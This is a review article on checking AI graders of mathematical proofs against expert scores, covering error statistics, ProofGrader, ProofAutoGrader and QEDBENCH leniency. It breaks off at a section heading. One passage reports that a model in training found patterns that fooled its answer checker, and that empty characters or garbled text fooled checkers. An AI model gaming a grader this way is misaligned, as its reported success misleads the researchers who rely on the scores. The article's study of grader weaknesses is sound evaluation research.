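# Reliability of AI Judges in Mathematics: Validating an Automated Grader Against Expert Scores

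## What an automated grader of mathematics does and what it is checked against

An automated grader of mathematics is a language model, together with its prompt and any reference material in the prompt, that scores written solutions to mathematical problems. Some papers call it an AI judge. Researchers use graders mostly to measure how well other language models do mathematics, but also to pick the best of several attempted proofs or to reward a model during training. The alternative is to have mathematicians read every solution, which is slow and expensive. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Google DeepMind's Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had human experts grade 840 proofs, as many as 14 models produce when each attempts 60 problems once.

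Checking an automated grader means comparing its scores with those qualified humans give to the same sample of solutions. The comparison treats the human score, called the expert score, as the truth, which is reasonable only if the humans graded carefully. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, two specialists graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled their disagreements. A complete proof earned full credit even if it looked nothing like the reference solution.

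### Final answers and proofs

Many problems have a number or a formula as their answer, and grading them means comparing the response's final answer with a known answer, called the key. Ordinary software can do some of this grading with hand-written rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers. When a checker passed an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers also rejected about 14% of the right answers, for example when a response gave 0.5π and the key had 90°, or when a response gave 180 minutes and the key had 3 hours. *TinyV* (2025) lists an even smaller mismatch, in which the key had +∞ and the response had ∞. Nobody can write a rule for every such variant, which is the main reason people turned to language models.

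When a problem asks for a proof, it already states the conclusion, so the grader can't just compare final answers. It has to check whether each step follows from the ones before it. It also has to judge whether each claim has enough justification, which good mathematicians can disagree about, and how much credit an unfinished attempt deserves.

Even when a proof problem has a short answer, getting that answer right does little to show that the proof is valid. One problem in the set that Luong and colleagues built asks for every strictly increasing function g from the real numbers onto the real numbers with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's model o3 tried g(x) = ax + b, found a = 5 and b = 0, and concluded that 5x was the unique solution. The answer is correct, but o3 considered only functions of the form ax + b, and the hard part of the problem is ruling out all the others. A grader that checked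 only the final answer would give this full marks, although it would earn little or no credit at an olympiad.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 117 correct answers that the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B gave to competition problems. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read the reasoning behind the answers and found it sound in 49.6% of cases. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems had sound reasoning.

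Those models are now old. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied eleven models, some newer and some older, and counted how often a right answer came from a shortcut such as guessing, partial enumeration or numerical search. The share ranged from 8.2% of right answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Among all solutions, right or wrong, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of those to textbook problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

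These figures cover physics and chemistry as well as mathematics, and the flagging was done by a panel of language models that agreed with human experts 75.4% of the time. More importantly, a shortcut in this sense is not always a wrong argument. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer, and plenty of mathematicians would accept it. The new figures therefore support the general worry but do not give the exact share of right answers that rest on wrong arguments.

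### What goes in and what comes out

Every grader receives the problem and the candidate solution. It may also receive a reference solution, which is known to be correct, and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points on that problem and the faults that lose them. A grader that has neither is grading without reference, which is harder.

An automated grader outputs either pass or fail, or a score from 0 to 7 as at the IMO. In his blog post *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024), Evan Chen, who has helped grade the IMO, explains what the scores traditionally mean. A 7 is a solved problem, a 6 has a tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired, and a 5 has a small gap away from the centre of the argument. The next score down is 2, for a lot of genuine progress, followed by 1 for significant progress. Special cases and busy work get 0. Under the older schemes, a contestant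 could get 2 points for solving either half of a problem and 7 for solving both.

The points on the grading scale are not evenly spaced, and most olympiad solutions score near one end or the other, so it is fairly natural to divide the scale into pass and fail. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) sets the cutoff at 6 points and allows its graders to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

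IMO organisers fix the marking scheme before the exam, as Chen explains in a later post (vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*). People who build benchmarks for language models often have to produce their own schemes. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the schemes from reference solutions, and their experts judged about 85% of the drafts reasonable and of high quality.

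Their scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is an example. The problem concerns a real polynomial P of degree n with distinct, nonzero roots. For some k smaller than n, every divisor of P of degree k has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction.

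| Points | Step that earns them |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reduce the problem to the case n = k + 1 |
| 2 | Remove one root at a time to get n polynomials, each with a zero among its n − 2 inner coefficients, and conclude that two of them have a zero in the same position |
| 2 | Deduce that removing both roots leaves a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row |
| 2 | Prove that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and different |

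The scheme also gives at most 3 points to a solution that stops after showing that two polynomials share a zero position, and at most 5 to one with a flawed proof of the last step. It deducts a point for small gaps and gives no credit for working through specific examples or for naming a theorem without using it.

With a list like this, grading is much closer to checking a page for known items. But a valid proof may take another route and contain none of them. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the scheme as a guide to the expected path and to credit sound alternatives. A grader needs the same freedom and the mathematical judgement to use it well.

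### Counting a grader's errors

Suppose that experts and a grader have both judged the same 200 proofs, with these (invented) results:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say correct | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Experts say incorrect | 30 | 90 | 120 |

The grader's sensitivity is the share of truly correct solutions that it passes, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. Its specificity is the share of truly incorrect solutions that it fails, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. It passes the other 25% of incorrect solutions, which is its leniency rate.

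Youden's J puts the two kinds of error into one number:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.90 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.65

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, which is right, since its marks carry no information. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, favour J because it does not depend on how many of the solutions happen to be correct. Plain agreement does depend on that. A grader that failed all 200 proofs unread would agree with the experts 60% of the time. (Scores from 0 to 7 call for other statistics, such as the average distance between the grader's mark and the expert's.)

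The 200 proofs form a calibration set, meaning a set of solutions that both the experts and the grader have scored, which is used to estimate the grader's error rates. These error rates help interpret the grader's marks on other solutions, which no expert will read. Without them, the raw pass rate, the share of solutions that the grader passes, can overstate how many are correct. In the table, the grader passes 102 of the 200 proofs, or 51%, but only 40% are correct.

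Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader tends to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. When few solutions are correct, most of the grader's errors are wrong passes, but as the share of correct solutions rises, wrong fails come to outnumber them. If 90% of the proofs had been correct, the grader in the table would have passed about 83.5% of all proofs. Its two kinds of error cancel only when about 71% of the proofs are correct.

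### Short answers are close to solved

By these measures, graders of final answers are already very good. Luong and colleagues built one called AnswerAutoGrader by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro with the problem, the candidate solution and the known answer. They compared its grades with human grades on 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 to olympiad problems with short answers. It passed 517 of the 525 right answers and failed 274 of the 275 wrong ones, so it matched the human grades on 791 of the 800 solutions, with a J of about 0.98.

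The task is narrow, however, because the prompt forbids any grading of the reasoning. The model only has to find the final answer in the text and decide whether it equals the known one, for instance whether "all real numbers except −4" is the same set as (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞). Luong and colleagues describe this as "primarily format matching". They had also made the matching easier by rewriting awkward problems. One original answer was "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers"; the rewritten problem asks how many such numbers lie between 2 and 2000, and the answer is 1009. Comparing two integers takes very little mathematics, and AnswerAutoGrader would pass o3's argument about straight lines, as its instructions require.

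A much weaker model can also do this kind of work. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini agreed almost perfectly with human annotators on whether the final answers to 80 problems were right. A single general-purpose model that had to judge both the answer and the reasoning agreed poorly with the annotators on the same problems.

Automated graders can be fooled even when they only check short answers. Huang and colleagues used small language models to check answers while training another model, and in some runs the model being trained found patterns that fooled the checker. In separate tests, empty characters and garbled text fooled many of these checkers. A checker's match rate on ordinary solutions is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it will grade solutions from a model trained to pass its checks.

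### What the marks are for

How good a grader has to be depends on what someone wants to do with its marks.

A mediocre grader can still be useful to a researcher who only wants to rank models. Collot and colleagues show that the measured gap between two models equals the true gap multiplied by J, so with a J of 0.65, a true lead of 10 percentage points shows up as 6.5. The lead keeps its direction, and a larger sample makes up for some of the lost signal.

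This holds only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on both models, and it may not. Suppose model A gets 40% of its proofs right and the grader in the table passes 51%. Model B gets only 35% right but writes more persuasively, so the grader's leniency rate on B's wrong proofs is 40% instead of 25%. The grader then passes 57.5% of B's proofs, ranking the worse model higher. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal in real data, though on biology questions. After a correction that assumed equal error rates, the comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

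Stating how good one model is requires an accurate estimate of its success rate. If a model proves 40% of olympiad problems but the grader passes 51% of its proofs, grading more proofs will not remove the error. The error can be corrected if the calibration set gives good estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity, but Fiedler warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is low.

The hardest use is judging a single proof, as when a student wants to know whether a solution is right or a mathematician wants to check a machine-written argument for a new lemma. Errors cannot average out over one proof, and knowing the grader's error rates does not reveal which marks are wrong. Of the 102 proofs that the grader passed in the table, 30 (29%) were incorrect. If the same grader marked a strong solver's work, with 90% of the proofs correct, only about 3% of its passes would be mistakes.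 Luong and colleagues recommend human verification of individual grades from their proof grader, ProofAutoGrader, even though its average scores over 30 problems closely follow the experts'.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust automated graders of proofs. Ma and colleagues make the best case that a well-built grader with good reference material can replace experts for many purposes. *QEDBENCH* supports the opposite view, that graders' errors are too systematic for experts to hand over the grading, since leniency varies sharply between fields of mathematics. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers can use an imperfect grader once they have measured its errors on a calibration set.

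## The case for letting automated graders stand in for experts

In May 2025, *MathArena* (2025), which tests language models on recent competitions, still used experts to grade proofs because automated grading was "currently insufficient". Software and a language model checked the short answers. Five months later, Ma and colleagues published a grader called ProofGrader. They argued that a grader's accuracy depends heavily on the model, the material it receives and the prompt's instructions for using that material, and that nobody had studied these choices systematically. They also argued that, with good choices, a grader comes close enough to experts to take over some of their work, such as finding the best of many proofs.

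### Building ProofGrader

Ma and colleagues collected 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the undergraduate Putnam competition. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof per problem. Experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Many versions of an automated grader then scored the same proofs.

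The two most important statistics here are the mean absolute error and the bias. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the grader's score and the expert's. The bias is the average of the grader's score minus the expert's, so a positive bias means the grader is too generous on average. A grader with no bias can still be inaccurate, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low.

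The table compares six base models. Each graded every proof once, with the same prompt, a reference solution and a marking scheme.

| Base model | Mean absolute error | Within one point of the expert | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 73.2% | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 62.7% | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 66.4% | +0.73 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 67.6% | +0.76 |
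| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 39.7% | +1.82 |

The less accurate graders were also more generous. GPT-4o, the only one of the six that does not reason at length before answering, gave almost two points too many on average.

Ma and colleagues also compared three prompts. The normal prompt tells the grader to use the marking scheme as guidance and to credit a valid alternative step as if it were the listed one. The strict prompt tells the grader to apply the scheme literally and penalize departures from it, and the basic prompt gives little guidance. The normal prompt worked best for o3, whose error rose to 1.10 under the strict prompt. But the strict prompt reduced the error to 1.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for o4-mini.

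The paper's explanation is that strong models can recognise an equivalent step, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. The bias figures suggest a simpler explanation. The strict prompt lowered all three graders' average scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which helped the two that had been too generous and hurt o3, which hadn't been. A later result fits either explanation. *QED-Nano* (2026) tested candidate graders on 438 human-graded solutions to find a cheap one for training a proof-writing model. The best performer was the small model GPT-OSS-20B with the strict prompt.

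From these comparisons, Ma and colleagues conclude that the base model matters much more than the reference material, which matters much more than the instructions. The instructions clearly matter least, since changing them moved the error by less than 0.2 points. But the ranking of the base model above the reference material depends on including GPT-4o. Replacing o3 with o4-mini, the least accurate of the other reasoning models, added 0.40 points of error, while taking away o3's reference solution and marking scheme added 0.72. Someone choosing among reasoning models would therefore do well to get the reference material right first.

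### Grading in stages

Ma and colleagues tried two ways of splitting grading into easier steps. In the first, the model decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then used that list to choose a score. Compared with grading in a single pass, this cut o4-mini's mean absolute error from 1.37 to 1.25 and DeepSeek-R1's from 1.36 to 1.30, but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. In the second, the model graded the proof, criticised its own grading and then gave a final verdict. This also raised o3's error, to 1.06, and did not improve o4-mini's.

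Bias again helps explain why only the weaker models improved. Listing the errors first made all the graders harsher, which cut o4-mini's bias from 0.76 to 0.32 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.73 to 0.53, but o3 was not too generous to begin with.

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, got far larger gains by grading in stages. They were interested in partial credit, which they expected to be harder than telling complete proofs from incomplete ones. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade in a single call, with only the problem and the candidate solution. They tested it on MathArena solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO, after dropping most of the solutions that had scored zero to balance the set. The model separated complete proofs from the rest quite well, but it almost never gave a score below 3, so hopeless attempts earned credit. Its mean absolute error was 2.32, higher than the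 1.87 that would have come from giving every solution the average score.

Their full workflow has five steps:

1. The model sorts known solutions to the problem into groups by approach.
2. It finds the group closest to the candidate solution.
3. It breaks the matching reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides seven points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the candidate, including contradictions with the reference, and awards points under the new scheme.

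The first, third and fourth steps don't depend on the candidate, so their results can be reused for every solution to the same problem. The workflow cut the error to 1.49. A variant that awards points for milestones, meaning intermediate statements that the candidate proves in the same or an equivalent form, cut it to 1.26. On a second set, which contained 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to IMO shortlist problems, the milestone variant cut the error from 1.76 to 1.20.

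Most of the improvement on the MathArena set came from the marking scheme. A shorter workflow, in which the model found a matching reference solution but wrote no scheme, still had an error of 2.27. This largely reconciles the two papers. ProofGrader's single pass already has a marking scheme in its prompt, so further stages have little to add. Mahdavi and colleagues use their stages to write the scheme and to pick the reference solution closest in approach to the candidate's.

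### Why repeated runs help

A grader can give the same proof different scores on different runs. ProofGrader therefore has o3 grade each proof five times, with the normal prompt and both kinds of reference material, and takes the median. The grader's best-known figures come from these medians: a mean absolute error of 0.926, 77.7% of scores within one point of the expert's, and a bias of 0.008. The medians are modestly more accurate than single runs, which had an average error of 0.981 and came within one point 75.5% of the time.

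A little algebra shows why. Suppose that on some proof the grader's average score over endless runs would miss the expert's score by b, and that individual runs scatter around that average with variance s². If n runs are independent, the expected squared error of their mean is

b² + s²/n

Averaging more runs reduces the error that varies between runs (s²) but not the error repeated in every run (b²). Ma and colleagues report a root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, of 1.265 for a single run and 1.169 for the mean of five. Squaring these gives roughly 1.60 = b² + s² and 1.37 = b² + s²/5, so s² is about 0.29 and b² about 1.31. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over problems. About four fifths of a single run's squared error therefore recurs in every run, and even unlimited runs would only lower the root mean squared error to about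 1.14.

The median has an advantage over the mean when most runs agree. If five runs score a proof 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3 and the expert gave it 0, the median matches the expert's score and the mean, 1.2, is more than a point off. In the ProofGrader tests, the mean had the smaller squared error but came within a point of the expert's score only 69.7% of the time.

Averaging repeated runs helps most when single runs are inconsistent. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a test of a small Nemotron model on 90 human-graded proofs, using the RefGrader protocol. The model's scores had a correlation with the human scores of 0.563 for one run and 0.726 for the mean of five, where 1 is a perfect linear match. If the runs are interchangeable, this increase implies that any two runs correlated only about 0.5 with each other.

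Mahdavi and colleagues, on the other hand, found no consistent benefit from repeating most of their workflows. Averaging four different workflows worked better, with an error of 1.11 on the shortlist problems, compared with 1.19 for the best single workflow. The formula implies this result if most of a workflow's error is persistent, because repeated runs share the same b, while different workflows have partly different ones.

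When a grader only passes or fails a proof, a stricter voting rule can improve agreement with experts more than a majority vote does. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, single runs of the cheap open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with experts on 85.1% of proofs on average. Passing a proof only if three runs all passed it raised agreement to 88.8%, while a majority vote of the same three runs reached 84.7%, no better than a single run. GPT-OSS-120B tended to pass too many proofs, and requiring unanimity removed passes that a single run had given by chance.

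### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

Low error on a benchmark is only indirect evidence that a grader can replace an expert, so Ma and colleagues also tested ProofGrader on selecting proofs, a task an expert might otherwise do. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts scored all 464 proofs. Each grader then picked one proof per problem, and its result was the average expert score of its picks.

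The proofs ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a simple pass-or-fail grader also built on o3. Always picking the proof with the highest expert score gave 4.62, the maximum for any selection method. ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the pass-or-fail grader and that maximum, falling short by about half a point per problem.

The pass-or-fail grader did badly partly because it cannot rank proofs within a group. If it passes four of the 16, a passing proof worth 5 points looks the same as one worth 7. If it fails all 16, as can easily happen on hard problems, it cannot identify the one with a useful partial result. A score from 0 to 7 preserves these differences, even when it is off by a point.

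ProofGrader also beat two methods that compare proofs in pairs. A full tournament among 16 proofs takes 120 comparisons, while ProofGrader needs 80 runs to grade each one five times. A knockout tournament takes only 15 comparisons, but it picked worse proofs than ProofGrader did. This supports the paper's broader claim that grading a proof once with good reference material is more useful than many comparisons by a model without it.

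This test is the best evidence for the optimistic position, because small errors in the scores matter only if they change which proof ranks first. However, it covers only 29 problems and one model's proofs. Experience with short-answer checkers suggests that using the grader to train a model, which Ma and colleagues have in mind as the next step, would be a much harder test of it.

### Ranking models

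ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues published a month after ProofGrader, is instead meant to score whole models on a benchmark of 60 proof problems, split evenly between a basic and an advanced set. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines for that problem and the candidate proof. Its instructions are to verify every step, to be careful with solutions that "pretend" to be correct, and not to deduct points for abandoned attempts if the final proof is complete. It can award only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points.

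For 14 models, ProofAutoGrader's average scores correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set. For another 170 internal systems that Google DeepMind had built while preparing for the 2025 IMO, the correlation on the advanced set was 0.87.

These figures are much higher than one would expect for single proofs, for three reasons. Averaging over 30 problems reduces independent random errors by a factof about 5.5, the square root of 30. Being equally generous to every model does not lower the correlation. The models' expert scores on the basic set also ranged from 11.9% to 89.0%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. The 170 internal systems came from a single project, so their scores were probably closer together, which may explain some of the drop to 0.87. The correlations are therefore good evidence that ProofAutoGrader can rank models on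 this benchmark, especially models that are far apart, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of its individual scores.

Researchers already use automated graders in place of experts. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) tests a method for solving competition problems on the same benchmark, and most of its published scores come from an automated grader. Human graders working blind scored one full run with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with Gemini 3 Pro, and their scores were highly consistent with the automated ones. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) extends automated grading beyond olympiads to 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Its grader is a model trained on many expert annotations.

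ProofAutoGrader is weakest in the middle of the scale. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an automated search that, without any hand-written rules about mathematics, produced a grader about 4 percentage points more accurate overall. Of the solutions that experts had rated almost correct, the new grader marked 70 as fully correct, compared with 98 for ProofAutoGrader. However, it also correctly marked fewer of the fully correct solutions.

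### Testing the graders on new proofs

Ma and colleagues compared more than 30 configurations and chose the one with the smallest error on their test set, 0.926. One objection to ProofGrader is that measuring the error on the same proofs used to choose the configuration tends to understate it, because a configuration can win partly by luck.

The effect is probably small. Several configurations built on o3 and GPT-5 had errors between 0.96 and 1.07, each with a margin of ±0.12 to 0.15, so their order may well be due to chance, but chance can't explain the lead over GPT-4o. The selection test is also a fairer check, since none of its 464 proofs were used to choose the configuration. However, its problems were probably not new, since all 29 date from 2025 and the original set contains exactly 29 problems from that year.

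A more serious worry is that ProofGrader used the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues regenerated the schemes with the same model and prompt, the error of a single o3 run rose from 0.96 to 1.16. On new problems, with schemes that no expert has used, ProofGrader's error should be closer to 1.16. The experts could also consult an optional AI-generated judgment while scoring, which may have drawn their scores towards a model's.

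In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Benjamin Grayzel chose his models, settings and voting rule using one sample of 200 graded proofs, then tested them on a separate 200. His graders had a reference solution but no marking scheme, and only had to match the experts' pass-or-fail verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 87.5% of the proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 86.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. The differences among the four models are small enough to be due to chance, but grading the sample cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

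Both of those samples came from the same 30 problems, so Grayzel repeated the test on the 435 proofs that Ma and colleagues had collected. His three cheap graders agreed with the experts on 88% to 90% of these proofs, compared with 78% for a grader that failed every proof. The general level of accuracy therefore carried over to new problems, although Gemma-4-31B went from the worst of the three to the best.

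These results strengthen the case for automated graders but qualify the claim that the base model matters most. When the grader had a reference solution and only had to decide pass or fail, a cheap model did as well as an expensive one.

### Planted errors and newer models

The results are much less encouraging when the errors are designed to be hard to find. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted subtle errors in them, each meant to lower the score by a certain number of points. Experts graded the 48 altered solutions. The main statistic was quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, counts large disagreements more heavily, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Two experts reached 0.76.

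Four models newer than o3 then graded the solutions using ProofGrader's prompt, a reference solution and a marking scheme. Each model graded every solution 16 times, and the most frequent score was used as the final score.

| Base model | Agreement with ProofGrader's prompt | Bias | Agreement with MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | +1.33 | 0.63 |
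| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | +1.89 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | +2.21 | 0.35 |

Three of the four gave far too many points, probably because a solution with a planted error is still mostly the reference solution, so a grader looking for the steps in the marking scheme finds nearly all of them. Using 16 runs instead of one raised agreement by at most 0.05. Ospanov and colleagues had set the models to produce nearly the same output each time, which left little random error to average away.

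The last column shows their own method, MABGrader. The model writes a defence of every score from 0 to 7, and then rates how fair each score is in light of its defence. A bandit algorithm, a standard way of dividing trials among options whose value is unknown, decides which score to examine next. In round t it chooses the score g with the largest value of

(average rating of g so far) + c·√(2 ln t / N)

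where N is the number of times that it has already examined g, and c controls how much it favours neglected options. Scores with good ratings get more attention, but so do those with few trials. The method improved agreement for three of the four models, which bears out the optimists' belief that design matters. It still left every model below the experts.

The test is harsher than ordinary use, since few solvers submit a copy of the official solution with a single hidden flaw. It also doesn't include o3, the model ProofGrader runs on. Stronger models have come out since all of these comparisons. The most capable models in Grayzel's test, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were already on sale in May 2026. A newer model can be a better grader even within the same family. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human scores better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on every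 measure, and scored the same proofs 0.34 points lower on average.

### Single grades

The other objection comes from the people who build these graders. Luong and colleagues relied on human experts for all their main results on proofs, and they advise having a human check individual grades. Defenders of automated grading can accept this advice and still argue for using the graders to rank models and choose among proofs, because neither task requires every grade to be right.

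ProofGrader scored 10.8% of proofs at least two points too high and 12.2% at least two points too low, so its near-zero bias comes from large errors that cancel. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs where its scores were furthest off. Some had received high scores because they had the expected sections and lemmas, even though the central claim was false. ProofGrader scored another proof too low. DeepSeek-R1 had begun it with wrong equations, then started again and reached a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument in such a case, but ProofGrader took points off for the abandoned attempt.

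ProofAutoGrader's prompt guards against that mistake, but the grader makes others. Luong and colleagues describe a solution that inferred B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C, which does not follow, and ProofAutoGrader missed the error. Another solution used an approach that the guidelines did not cover and omitted a necessary condition from its key lemma, namely that a certain segment has a fixed slope. With the condition restored, the lemma is easy to prove and the rest of the argument works. The human grader gave the solution 6 points out of 7, but ProofAutoGrader marked it as wrong.

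## The case for keeping experts in charge of the grades

The case for leaving the grades to experts is that many of the mistakes automated graders make are systematic. These graders tend to pass proofs that experts fail, more so in some fields than in others. Repeated grading would correct most random mistakes, but neither it nor stricter instructions do much to correct systematic ones.

### How often flawed proofs pass

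The *QEDBENCH* team collected 272 problems in ten fields, from analysis to graph theory, and rephrased each one to make published solutions harder for models to recall. Five models attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Experts gave each proof one of six scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A score of 0.9 or more counts as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

Seven models graded the same proofs, using a rubric for each problem that described what earns each score. The table shows the most generous model, the harshest, and the one that agreed most closely with the experts. The approximate figures and the values of Youden's J are calculated from the published rates.

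| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 0.53 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts' only because its errors partly cancel. Out of every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 that the experts had failed and failed about 8 that they had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro was the better grader, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed by the experts' standard.

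That standard is strict. A proof with one small, isolated mistake gets 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a proof that leaves a small point unexplained gets 0.9 and passes. Some of the 38% must therefore be disagreement about how serious a slip is, and the leniency rate doesn't separate those cases from worthless proofs that got through. GPT-5.2 Pro looks much better on average scores. Its average was 0.830, compared with 0.795 for the experts, and its mean absolute error was 0.13. On a seven-point scale, that error would be about 0.9 points, close to ProofGrader's error on olympiad problems, although the two scales divide credit differently. The optimists and the pessimists are therefore looking at errors of fairly similar size, but an error that hardly moves an average can still put a proof on the wrong side of the pass mark.

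AI judges show the same bias toward acceptance outside mathematics. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their high accuracy hid this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

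Voting didn't fix the problem, as a majority vote of the 14 models rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues let any four models veto an item, the share rose to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto rule is a milder form of the unanimity rule that helped GPT-OSS-120B with olympiad proofs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives the statistical reason majority votes help so little. In its tests on general tasks, the judges' errors were not independent, so extra votes often repeated the same mistake.

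The exact rates will not apply to proof grading, because checking comments on a beginner's program is a very different task and most of these models are now old. But *QEDBENCH*, which tested different models on a different task, also found a weakness in rejecting bad work.

### Generous in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

The *QEDBENCH* graders' bias varied by field, which makes it harder to correct than a uniform bias. Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' in combinatorics, compared with 0.11 higher over all fields, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher in combinatorics. In complex analysis, some graders scored lower than the experts, including DeepSeek-V3 by 0.14 and Grok 4 by 0.15.

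The team's explanation is that experts in complex analysis accept a contour integral that omits routine steps, while models take off points for the missing steps. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, models reward arguments that look rigorous but contain errors.

The published averages are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the grader's error rates are the same in every field. Just as a grader with fixed error rates underrates strong models and overrates weak ones, it will underrate proofs in easy fields and overrate them in hard ones, and the solvers did far worse in combinatorics than in complex analysis. With error rates close to DeepSeek-V3's (40% of flawed proofs passed, 12% of sound ones failed), a grader would pass 85.6% of the proofs in a field where 95% are sound, and 59.2% in a field where only 40% are. It would look harsh in the first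 field and generous in the second, even though it treated sound and flawed proofs the same way in both. Telling the two explanations apart requires the leniency rate and the rate of wrong fails for each field. If the error rates do vary by field, correcting for them requires a separate calibration in each.

The numbers for single fields are also uncertain. The solvers' published pass rates in combinatorics (9.1%, 27.3% and 72.7%) are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests the field had only 11 problems. Complex analysis may have had even fewer. When the team sorted 214 of the problems by whether a solution was available online, only six came from that field.

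Whatever its cause, this leniency makes a benchmark less useful for finding where a model is weak. By the experts' scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved every problem on differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. A grader that inflates scores most where the model fails most will shrink that gap.

AI graders are not always generous, though. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), which tested them on open-ended exam questions, the standard prompt sometimes produced grades that were too low in early runs. The researchers added a version that allowed more partial credit to see whether it came closer to human grading.

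### Credit for the look of a proof

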